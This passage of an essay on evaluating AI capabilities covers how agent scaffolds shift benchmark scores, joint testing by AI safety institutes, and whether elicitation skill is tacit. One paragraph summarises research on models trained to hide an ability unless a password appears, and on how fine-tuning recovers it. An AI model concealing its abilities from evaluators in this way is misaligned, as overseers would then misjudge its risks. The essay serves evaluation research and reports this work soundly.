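| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 8.4% | 44.2% | 52.6% |
| SERA-32B | 26.4% | 35.8% | 33.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 15.6% | 26.2% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before fine-tuning | 14.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% | 25.2% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% | 49.7% |

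SWE-Lego's fall to 8.4% in OpenCode is an extreme case of a spurious failure. The model wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read, so most runs contained no usable action. SERA and Nex-N1 failed completely in Claude Code until the researchers worked around a conflict between its fixed context limit and theirs. An evaluator would easily notice a complete failure but could mistake 8.4% for a real result, especially without SWE-Lego's OpenHands score for comparison.

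Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes these differences, because the original models' scores vary by fewer percentage points between scaffolds. But low scores have less room to fall in points, and the case is weaker in relative terms. In mini-SWE-agent, the original Qwen3-32B keeps only 28% of its OpenHands score, whereas the fine-tuned SWE-Lego keeps 71%. The researchers also used published OpenHands scores for the fine-tuned models instead of rerunning them, so part of the drop could come from other differences in the setup.

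Whichever explanation is right, an evaluator who tested Nebius only in mini-SWE-agent would report 20% for a model that can reach about 50%. Mini-SWE-agent works very well for frontier models, but it is the worst choice for three of these four. Giving two of the models a generic prompt to write a plan before starting work raised their scores in Claude Code and OpenCode by only about 2 points.

Nobody has shown that the leading closed models depend on their home scaffold to this extent. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code, giving the pair an advantage outsiders can't copy. If the effect were large for Opus 4.5, METR's comparison should have shown it, at least on tasks like METR's.

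### Tasks the scaffold was not built for

In the first of Palisade Research's two hacking competitions in March 2025, Palisade entered an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a prompt for hacking challenges. It solved 19 of the 20 challenges, as many as the entries that took 17 and 500 hours to build. Petrov and Volkov also entered the agent that Turtayev and colleagues had tuned for InterCode-CTF, which solved only 14. The entries may not all have used the same model, but the result suggests that an agent experts tuned for one benchmark months earlier can do worse than a current product with a suitable prompt.

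The next competition began five days after the first ended. The 500-hour agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges, and the off-the-shelf Claude Code entry solved 5. Petrov and Volkov attribute Palisade's poor results to their harness, which was not designed to interact with machines outside its own environment, as about two thirds of the challenges required. They had left such challenges out of the first competition to make it easy for AI teams to take part.

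A rough calculation suggests that the missing connection accounts for about 10 of the 15 challenges that separated the entry from the 500-hour agent. About 21 of the 62 challenges needed no outside machine, and the entry solved 5 of those, or 24%. If it had done equally well on the rest, it would have solved about 15 in all, 10 more than it did. Better design or a better model would then account for the other 5. An experienced elicitor would probably have spotted the missing connection by reading the first few transcripts. A newcomer could have spotted it the same way, but the previous week's excellent result gave them little reason to look.

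The 17-hour entrant's notes give examples of smaller adjustments to a task. Most were changes to the prompts for two types of challenge. They discouraged the model from guessing the flag, made it inspect the challenge carefully before choosing a strategy, and recommended tools that are easier for language models to use.

A better scaffold also helps more on some software tasks than on others. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On SWE-bench Pro, where the model repairs a known fault in existing software, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. The strongest DeepSeek model scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator who looked only at this benchmark could reasonably conclude that mini-SWE-agent was good enough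 for strong models.

ProgramBench gave the opposite result. In its tasks, the model must recreate a whole program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. The weaker models gained little from OpenCode, but the strongest gained most. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7% in OpenCode and 52.3% in Claude Code. Hu and colleagues suggest that only capable models can use a complicated scaffold on such open-ended work, and that these models no longer need one on familiar repair tasks. They also note that developers may have trained their models specifically for repair tasks, which have been popular for years.

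Hu and colleagues added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.6 points. Helper agents with jobs specific to this benchmark, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised it by 5.9 points, but general-purpose helpers lowered it. With everything combined, the score reached 50.3%, close to that of the commercial tools. In one case, plain mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while the improved version ran it 43 times and passed 68%.

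Shortening old parts of the conversation lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points and DeepSeek's by 3.9. Shortening is usually a sensible default for long runs, but ProgramBench requires the model to remember many small requirements, and shortening may remove them. The agents also took far fewer steps with shortening on, so they may have stopped before finishing. Both models ran without reasoning, as in Starace's study, and with a limit of 300 steps instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000. The effects could therefore be larger or smaller with reasoning on and the full step limit.

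### Conditions for relying on a default

A default harness is most likely to be good enough if someone has already shown that it works with the model being tested, or at least with a closely related model that takes the same tool formats and fails in similar ways. Popularity and a long list of features are much weaker evidence. METR found that AutoGPT, which was popular at the time, did worse than a setup with a few simple instructions and two tools, and the most elaborate harnesses on MLE-bench had no advantage over a single session.

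The default also has to suit the task. The evidence for it comes mostly from programming and machine learning, where the agent can test its own work and developers have strong commercial reasons to train their models well. Safety evaluators often care about other abilities, such as attacking a remote network, and a scaffold that does well on code may lack something essential for those tasks. Difficulty matters too, since Opus 4.7's best scaffold on easy GAIA questions was its worst on hard ones.

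New models are the hardest case and the ones safety evaluators most need to test. Before a model's release, hardly anyone outside the developer has used it, so nobody can know whether an existing scaffold suits it. The record since o1 is fairly encouraging, because models now get much more training as agents and METR's general scaffolds have kept up with the models it checked. But METR learned this by having experienced people try alternative scaffolds and read the failed runs. An evaluator with only the default score for a new model can't tell whether it resembles Opus 4.5, which did about as well in a plain loop as in its developer's own tool, or o1-preview.

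## Do junior evaluators get lower scores than experts?

A junior team testing o1-preview might have stopped at the default score, but no published study appears to have compared the scores that evaluators with different levels of experience get using the same model, tasks and harness.

The nearest substitute for a direct comparison is a series of exercises in which several government institutes tested the same model. Their scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points on one simple test and up to 9.4 on another, but the institutes didn't report how experienced their staff were. There are more studies of people using chatbots, but they are less relevant because chatbot users and evaluators do different tasks. Based on this evidence, some juniors would probably report lower scores than experts, but there is no usable estimate of the difference.

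### Several institutes, one model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, published the results of this pilot exercise. The benchmarks were old and probably too easy for the model, but the network wanted to learn about the testing process.

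One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same examples. The US team measured 96.4%, the UK team 94.8% and the Singapore team 89.9%. The teams then shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed different amounts of text for the reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which means the setup had caused roughly six in ten of the failures in its first run.

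These were national institutes with technical experts who met every week, so experts can make this kind of mistake too. It was discovered because two other teams had different numbers. A junior evaluator working alone wouldn't have had that warning.

The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, to see how much the differences mattered. The F1 score in the table combines how much of the correct answer the model gave with how little else it included.

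| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | None | Yes | Prescriptive, with extra time spent on tuning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

The 9.4-point gap between the US and UK teams is a fair indication of how much professionals can raise scores on a simple test by putting more work into the prompt. It doesn't measure a difference in skill, because the UK team could presumably have written a more elaborate prompt if that had been its role in the exercise.

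The network's next exercise is less relevant. It tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages and was not meant to improve elicitation of their abilities, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

In the third exercise, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, called E and F, on the hacking benchmarks Cybench and InterCode. Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) reports that the teams agreed on common settings, including ten attempts per task, and then divided the variations among themselves. One team might change the temperature, for example, while another removed a tool. Any difference between their results therefore reflects the settings they varied, so the exercise can't show whether one team was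 better at elicitation. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) credits its own AI Office with "deep technical expertise", but nobody compared the teams' expertise.

The exercise did test two common pieces of prompting advice. One new prompt asked for explicit step-by-step reasoning, and another added a worked example. On InterCode, Model E solved 67.5% of tasks with the original prompt and about 62% and 63% with the new ones. Model F fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. The full statistical analysis found no significant effect of prompts, so the drops may be due to chance, but a junior who applied this advice would have gained nothing. If experts do score higher on such tasks, the reason is probably something other than common prompting advice.

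The teams also found faults in the test environment. A keyword search detected signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed InterCode attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. The faults found by the search didn't necessarily all cause failures, and Seah and colleagues note that a more capable model could probably have worked around many of them.

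In the 2024 pilot, the teams found faults because their scores disagreed. Comparing scores would not have revealed faults in the setup they shared for the hacking exercise, because those faults affected every team. Similarly, if an organisation's juniors and experts all use one standard harness and accept its defaults, they may report nearly identical scores even when those scores are too low.

### Novices using chatbots

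Early research found that novices wrote poor prompts. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people without AI expertise design prompts for a chatbot, and saw them try ideas opportunistically instead of testing them systematically. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 120 beginning programmers write and edit prompts for a model that produces code. The students struggled even with problems at their own level. That study is unusually close to an evaluation because software, rather than the student, decided whether the code was correct. Both studies used models that are now long outdated, and because they included only novices, they don't show how much better an expert would have done.

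In a much larger medical trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people using their own methods.

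About 26 of those 60 points were lost because the models made worse suggestions in conversation than when they had the whole scenario. In the transcripts, they mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases on average. Users had often left something out, and 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with only part of the necessary information. The other 34 points were lost because users did not put the model's correct suggestion in their final answer.

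An evaluator can't lose points in that last way, because the harness scores the model's own answer. Leaving out information is more like poor elicitation, and Meta's prompt for its exploitation tests also left out information. But an evaluator writes one prompt for many tasks and can read the transcripts and run everything again, whereas a patient has one conversation. The medical trial is therefore weak evidence about evaluators, and we can't use its very large effect to estimate how much an evaluator's skill changes scores.

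Biology gives a more mixed picture. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biosecurity problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some participants could use several leading models and others only the internet. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49% and people with access to models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the figures were 61% and 42%. However, people with models matched the average model on a test about human pathogens, and they beat the best model by 28% to 21% on Humanity's Last Exam. (A few participants had found questions from that exam online.)

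Zhang and colleagues ran the models "alone" on these question sets in a default harness, Inspect's built-in multiple-choice solver, with no worked examples. On several tests, this setup elicited better performance from the models than people did in long conversations with them. That is a good argument for giving juniors a harness. The researchers did not try to tune the default, however, so we don't know how much an expert could have improved on it.

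The participants were also novices in biology, but some had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts, and the group included expert red teamers, people who test AI systems by attacking them. Participants with models beat the study's biology specialists on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But the specialists had to work without AI, so this doesn't show whether a biologist gets more from a model than a layperson does. Knowing the subject may not be enough to use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors using a language model did worse at diagnosis than the model by itself.

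A few studies compare users by experience. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) recorded more than 7,000 actions by students doing data analysis. Students with more technical experience wrote clearer prompts and asked the AI for improvements more readily, but a time limit may have removed the difference in their results. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes conflicting results in earlier research. In some studies of customer support, consulting and programming, AI helped the least experienced workers most, while in others it helped experts more.

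Novices may also be satisfied too soon. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), people with little experience of language models wrote shorter queries and rated the model's performance higher than experienced users did. In the biology study, people with access to models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. An evaluator with the same tendency would be quick to accept a low score. This seems the most plausible reason a junior evaluator would underestimate a model, but neither study tested it on people doing evaluations.

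### An audit of 18,574 papers

*Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, provides the largest body of data on weak testing. They used an AI model to extract details from 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education or science. They then compared the model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the 12,668 papers with enough data, the median gap was 10.45 points. That is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, so the typical paper tested a model well behind the best available.

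This gap measures which model the researchers chose, not how well they elicited its capabilities. The index gives each model a fixed value, so a team that got everything possible out of GPT-4o mini would have the same gap as a team that sent it one careless prompt.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Only 746 of the papers in the comparison state when the test took place, and their median gap is 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for the others, and if an estimate is too late, they would be comparing a model with rivals that didn't exist when it was tested. Authors who report the date may also be more careful in general. The audit doesn't test why researchers used weaker models. Cost, access or slow publication may have mattered more than inexperience.

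Another figure from the audit is more relevant to elicitation. Among 524 full texts about reasoning models, 111 (21.2%) state whether reasoning was switched on. Some providers have switched it off by default, so readers of the other papers can't rule out that the researchers tested a weakened model. But the figure measures what researchers reported. Many who didn't mention the setting may have chosen a good one, and experts can forget to report it as easily as juniors can.

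*Frontier Lag* also gives a worked example that multiplies the effects of several testing shortcomings, leaving only about 12% of the best available capability. This figure is not an estimate of the effect of evaluator skill either, because four of the factors, including those for scaffolds and tools, come from comparisons in which the model also changed.

### Other advantages that experts have

Even if experts did get higher scores, their experience in elicitation might not be the reason. Glazunov and Brand are professional vulnerability researchers, so they knew that someone hunting for software flaws would want a debugger. A junior evaluator with a security background might also have thought of that, even if a senior evaluator who had only tested language skills might not. If subject knowledge explains the difference, pairing juniors with specialists would help more than general training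 in elicitation.

Time is another possible explanation. The US institute spent longer on its SQuAD2.0 prompt and got the best score, so giving a junior an extra week might work about as well as hiring an expert. More time doesn't always help, though. In Palisade Research's first competition, an entry that took 17 hours tied with one that took 500.

Senior people may also have better access. They are more likely to know someone at the company that made the model, and may be able to get a version with fewer refusals, permission to fine-tune or a bigger computing budget. Access can also depend on the organisation. A junior at METR could have used OpenAI's written guide to its Codex scaffold, which an expert elsewhere might not have had. A simple comparison between METR and a new organisation would not separate this advantage from skill.

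### The missing experiment

A fair test could compare 20 junior evaluators with 20 experts. The juniors would be able to program but have less than a year's experience of evaluation, and the experts would have elicited several models before. The same proportion of each group would know the subject of the tasks. Everyone would get the same model, harness, dev set and computing budget, and five working days to change the prompts, tools and scaffold as they liked. The organisers would then run each person's final setup on a test set that no participant had seen.

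The organisers would also run the unmodified default harness, which needs no participants. If the juniors and experts both beat it by ten points, the default is poor but a junior can fix it in a week. If the juniors score about the same as the default and the experts beat it by ten points, the improvement depends on expertise that the juniors don't have.

All participants' runs would need to be scored the same way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared a benchmark's own scoring program with an AI judge on 2,160 agent runs, and the two agreed on only 56.2% of them. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time. If participants could choose how to score their runs or which failures to excuse, those choices could easily hide a difference in elicitation.

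Suppose that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the difference between the two group averages is then

√(10²/20 + 10²/20) ≈ 3.2 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends about 6.4 points in each direction, so a measured difference of 10 points would mean a true difference of roughly 4 to 16. The experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a 5-point difference. It would need more than 60 people in each group to detect a 5-point difference reliably.

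The 10-point spread is a guess. The three institutes' SQuAD2.0 scores have a standard deviation of about 5, and using that instead would halve the standard error. But evaluators of agents have more decisions to make, and the choice of scaffold alone can move a score by more than 10 points, so their results probably vary more than the SQuAD2.0 scores do.

Running each setup more often would help less than recruiting more people. On a hypothetical test of 50 tasks, where the model has an even chance of passing 25 and always gets the same result on the rest, luck would give the score from a single run a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging five attempts at each task would reduce that to 2.2 points, but the standard error of the difference between the groups would fall only from 3.2 to 2.8, because most of the spread comes from differences between people.

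Another 20 juniors could do the same work with a checklist. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) would be a good starting point. The institutes' network, now under a new name, wrote it for outside evaluators and warns that a model may not display all its abilities under default settings. It recommends that evaluators:

- try out prompts on two to five questions before tuning on a larger set, and keep a separate set for the final result;
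- record every change, the reason for it and its effect;
- choose the reasoning effort to suit the purpose of the test;
- read transcripts, especially those of failed runs;
- investigate if the score differs greatly from the one the developer published.

The document leaves the special problems of testing agents to other guides, so the organisers would have to add advice on scaffolds, tool formats and token budgets.

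They would also have to check that the juniors used the list. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of 16 people who asked an AI assistant for help with software, some participants called the prompting guidelines "not necessary" because they found revising their own prompts quicker. Written advice may work better for some parts of the job than others. In the study of students doing data analysis, a live demonstration improved their prompts, but the researchers thought that learning to judge the AI's output would probably take guided practice. A junior with a checklist might therefore write better instructions and still misread a failed run.

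With 20 people in each group, the experiment could show whether a checklist makes a large difference, but not what share of the gap between juniors and experts it closes. If the experts scored 10 points higher than the juniors without a checklist, and the checklist group scored halfway between, the confidence interval for that share would run from about 0% to 100%.

The cost and the difficulty of recruiting may explain why nobody has done this. The 60 participants would each work for a week, and 20 experienced elicitors would be hard to find. AISI has paid about $10 for a long hacking run. At that price, five attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $2,500 per person, or $150,000 for everyone, not counting tuning runs. Using AI models in place of juniors would be cheaper, but they would probably be a poor substitute. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated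 ones, the simulated users did better and didn't show the same variation.

The international network could do a smaller version during its next joint exercise. Each team would tune the same model separately before sharing any code, and report how much experience its staff had. With one team from each of the ten members, split evenly into more and less experienced groups, and the same 10-point spread, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 6.3 points. The difference would have to be nearly 15 points to be statistically significant.

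## Is elicitation skill tacit, or only not yet written down?

A checklist can pass on only the knowledge that someone has put into words. If experts also rely on judgement that they can't explain, a new evaluator with good software and a good checklist will still miss some of what a model can do. The reasoning behind this worry runs as follows:

1. Getting a model to show its full ability takes judgement.
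2. Nobody can put all of that judgement into written rules or software.
3. Junior staff don't have it yet.
4. So when junior staff run standard tests, the scores are too low.

The hardest of these points to settle is whether people can write such judgement down. Sociologists have studied a similar question in physics laboratories since the 1970s. Even the claim that elicitation takes judgement needs some qualification.

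### Does full elicitation take judgement?

Some large gains take almost none. Raising a token budget, for example, costs money but needs no particular skill.

Fine-tuning can replace some of the craft of prompting. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the ability out without it. Fine-tuning was the most effective method. Giving the model worked examples did reasonably well when combined with prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply. Some of the models concealed the ability in a way that was harder to undo, called circuit breaking, and only fine-tuning and training against refusals succeeded on them.

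An evaluator who can fine-tune a model depends less on finding the perfect prompt, but needs good demonstrations of the task and someone who can judge their quality. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* lists other ways this training can fall short. A model might do a task better with an inhuman strategy than by imitating people, or it might need more examples than the evaluator has. The researchers with the password also knew which ability they were looking for, whereas an evaluator with a new model doesn't. Many outside evaluators can't fine-tune the model.

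Judgement therefore matters most when a model is unfamiliar, fine-tuning is unavailable and the failures have no known cause, as in much pre-release testing.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s. He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's face or ride a bicycle, but they can't state the rules they follow.

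The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that "cannot be, or has not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. An evaluation team will always need experts if elicitation skill cannot be written down, but if it just hasn't been written down yet, the team needs someone to spend a few weeks writing.

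Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

According to Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book, *relational* tacit knowledge covers things that people could in principle describe if someone made the effort. The expert may be keeping a trick secret, or may not realise that others need to hear it. For example, an elicitor who always checks that reasoning is switched on might never think to mention the check.

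*Somatic* tacit knowledge is knowledge of how to do something with the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. A physicist could write down equations for balancing, but they would do little to help someone learn to ride.

People acquire *collective* tacit knowledge by living in a community, because the right thing to do depends on a social context that keeps changing. They learn to speak their native language acceptably this way, mostly without studying its rules.

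Somatic knowledge hardly matters in elicitation, where all the work happens in text. Knowledge of how a token budget or a tool format affects results is relational, since people have already written much of it down. But a smaller part of the skill may be collective. METR's 2024 guidelines ask evaluators to declare, among other things, that they don't expect another team to improve significantly on their score. To judge that, evaluators need a sense of what other teams can currently do, which people mostly get by working in the field.

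### The TEA laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser. Researchers in Quebec had built the first one, and groups in the United States and Britain wanted their own.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the journals contained very good information about how to build the laser, but everyone who worked from the articles alone ended up with something that looked like a laser but produced no beam. The only people who succeeded had spent time in a laboratory with a working one.

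The builders who failed didn't know that the inductance of one wire mattered. Inductance is a wire's resistance to rapid changes in current, and it increases with length. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode, but not how close the two had to be. The capacitor was big and heavy, so anyone working from the diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the wire too long. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, so they built one too.

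Someone who understands the problem can write the advice in one sentence: "Keep that wire short." This was relational knowledge, similar to the missing instruction that Glazunov and Brand added to Naptime's prompt. Personal contact helped because visitors could see things their hosts had not thought to write down. A junior who sits beside an experienced elicitor for a week might pick up useful habits in the same way.

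However, a working TEA laser could make a laboratory wall smoke, so builders always knew when they had failed. An evaluator who measures a score of 30% can't tell from it whether elicitation failed, because 30% might be all the model can do.

### The quality of sapphire

Collins's later study of sapphire is closer to capability testing, because mistakes in that experiment usually produce a number that is too low. Physicists were measuring the "quality factor", or Q, of sapphire crystals, which is high when a vibrating crystal loses energy slowly. A team at Moscow State University had been reporting values up to 4 × 10⁸ for about twenty years. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, one eighth as much.

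To measure Q, the physicists hang a crystal in a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, make it vibrate and time how long the vibration takes to die away. The crystal can lose energy to the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, but it is very unlikely to gain any by accident. So most errors lower the measured Q, just as most faults in a test setup lower a model's score.

Physicists from Glasgow University visited Moscow for a week in 1998, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow group still could not measure a high Q. Over three weeks, they then tried twenty ways of hanging one Russian crystal and never got a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. The Russians later checked their notebooks and found that this crystal was worse than they had thought. In June 1999, the same Russian came back for another week with a different crystal, and together they measured a Q above 10⁸.

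Some of what the Glasgow group learned was easy to state afterwards. A very short thread wastes fewer attempts, and a moderate vacuum is good enough until the final measurement. Other lessons were about degree. The thread needed a little grease, and the Moscow team had mentioned pork fat in a book, but nobody could say exactly how much to use. One Glasgow experimenter judged the amount by the band of grease left on the crystal.

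The group's leader thought the main lesson was patience. When several runs in one morning gave the same value, the group used to be tempted to accept it, but their visitor would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed it. Evaluators can easily make the same mistake of accepting a result too soon when repeated runs of one setup give similar scores.

The sapphire case also shows that people can overlook published advice. The Moscow team's book contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a rough diagram. METR's guidelines list several dozen kinds of failure, and a newcomer who has read them all may still not know which to look for first.

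High readings were also possible without personal contact. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the result independently with tungsten wire. Elicitation should also be easier to write down than sapphire measurement, because software can record every prompt and command an elicitor uses, while sapphire measurement depends on manual work and materials.

### When skill turns into equipment

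Collins himself provides the main objection to the idea that such skill has to stay with people. He describes how difficult procedures become routine as researchers tell each other their tricks, scientists work out why a trick works, or someone packages the whole experiment in a "turnkey" form that needs no special skill. He thought sapphire measurement was already heading that way.

Elicitation has changed in the same way. METR built Triframe for one puzzling model, and anyone can now use it. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* introduces Docent, software that searches transcripts for corrupted tasks and faults in the scaffold. In one demonstration, it found that an agent had tried to use software packages that were missing. Turtayev and colleagues had found the same kind of fault in InterCode-CTF by reading logs.

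But Collins also argues that as long as science keeps developing, new experiments will go through a stage when nobody fully understands them. During that stage, experimenters can pass on some of the skill only by working together. Sapphire stays the same from year to year, but elicitors may have to start over when a new kind of model, such as o1-preview, comes out.

The objection is therefore convincing for any one skill, given enough time. It is weaker for the newest models, because the software contains what experts learned from earlier ones.

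### AISI's elicitation protocol

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tried to write the skill down. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how staff run elicitation experiments and produced a checklist of good practice. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft". It says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, which makes it hard for researchers to build on each other's work.

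A newcomer with scientific training could do the scientific part of elicitation without having elicited anything before. Researchers establish a baseline, such as the score with an ordinary prompt, to measure how much a new technique adds. They choose a specific type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They also check for data leakage, where information about the answers gets into the tuning or the test, and allow for differences between the tasks used for tuning and those used for testing.

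The protocol also has staff report results in consistent formats and shared documents, and include negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Negative results could be especially useful to juniors, since part of an expert's advantage is presumably remembering what didn't work. But a negative result for one setup may not hold for another, as Zhou and colleagues found when they removed tool descriptions in two scaffolds.

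The checklist gives advice on designing prompts and building scaffolds. Staff should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. The institute treats some of the more intuitive or creative parts of the work as "evolving norms". Its community of practitioners shapes these norms, and a working group coordinates the effort.

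That arrangement resembles collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by belonging to a group. An evaluator elsewhere can follow the checklist but can't join the discussions that update the norms. Still, a norm may be "evolving" only because nobody has finished writing it down. The institute does not report whether scores rose after staff adopted the protocol, so it is hard to tell how much of the skill the checklist covers.

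*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers evaluators to AISI's protocol and adds numbers to one part of it. It suggests using 70–80% of a test's questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score.

These percentages would work badly on a small agent test. Of 50 tasks, only 10 to 15 would be left for the final score. If the model solves about half of them on one attempt each, the standard error is √(0.25/10) ≈ 16 points with 10 tasks and √(0.25/15) ≈ 13 points with 15. A real improvement of 15 points could be indistinguishable from noise. The network warns that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. An evaluator has to know when to depart from the rule, but a statistics course can teach that.

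### Rules that leave the judgement to the reader

Other rules contain words that two careful evaluators could apply quite differently.

| Rule | Source | What the evaluator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a failure as real if it has no "obvious fix" | METR | Whether someone with more experience would see a fix |
| Make a "good-faith best effort" to remove real failures on the dev set | METR | Which ideas to try, and how much work is enough |
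| Detect and fix "egregious failures" | UK AI Security Institute | Whether an ordinary-looking failure is one of them |
| Investigate "substantial discrepancies" from published scores | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | How large a difference has to be, and what could have caused it |

The word "obvious" causes the most trouble. Glazunov and Brand's extra sentence seems obvious now, but they left it out of Naptime's first version.

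METR's procedure for outside reviewers doesn't solve this problem. The reviewer reads the test-set transcripts and checks that every failed run has an explanation and belongs to a permitted category. One permitted category is real failures that the evaluators tried and failed to fix on the dev set. A less skilled evaluator will fix fewer problems, so more failures will fall into this category. The reviewer can see that the team followed the procedure, but may not be able to tell from the paperwork how good the team's attempts were.

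METR could make the rule stricter, for example by defining an obvious fix as a change of fewer than ten lines that turns at least half of the reruns into successes and doesn't lower the score on other dev tasks. A junior could easily apply that definition, but only after someone had thought of the change, and it is much harder to write rules for thinking of a change than for testing it. A list of known fixes can help with problems others have already met, but a new model may have different problems.

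Collins recommends that experimenters report how hard a result was to get, which could convey some of an expert's patience in writing. In his invented example, a team needed 17 months and about 165 runs for its first success, and now needs around seven runs for each new sample. Evaluators could also report how many setups they tried, how long they spent, and how much work they did after the last improvement. A newcomer who read that an expert had needed forty setups for a similar model would be less likely to stop after a few.

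### Sorting the parts of the skill

The table divides four parts of an elicitor's job according to how a junior could get the necessary knowledge.

| Part of the job | Already in software | Could be written down, but often isn't | Learned by practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting budgets | Enforcing limits and counting tokens | How much each kind of task needs | Seeing whether a run was close to success when it stopped |
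| Reading failed runs | Transcript viewers and searches for known faults | Each model's bad habits and their remedies | Suspecting that an ordinary-looking failure has a simple cause |
| Improving the setup | Ready-made agents, and messages that tell an idle agent to continue | Suitable tool formats, and changes that others have tried without success | Thinking of a new fix and guessing what else it might harm |
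| Stopping | Ending a run at its limit | How many setups experts needed for similar models | Deciding that more work would add little |

The boundaries between these columns move. In June 2026, AISI released an Engineering Playbook on how it builds and runs evaluations, covering the testing framework, safe containment, connections to model providers, researchers' working environments and hosting large models. AISI says that much of the infrastructure work behind evaluations is "invisible, rarely documented", and that every serious team has had to develop it from scratch. An outsider might have mistaken some of this knowledge for craft when it was only undocumented.

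The playbook's five parts mostly cover infrastructure and do little to help an evaluator interpret a failed run. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives a step-by-step method for finding out why agents succeed or fail. AISI's *Blog* also lists Transect, an open-source tool from October 2026 that helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to investigate closely. With these tools, evaluators can check an interpretation against the transcript, but they still have to come up with it themselves.

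Some written knowledge is also private, such as OpenAI's guide to its Codex scaffold, and juniors without access may have to rediscover it.

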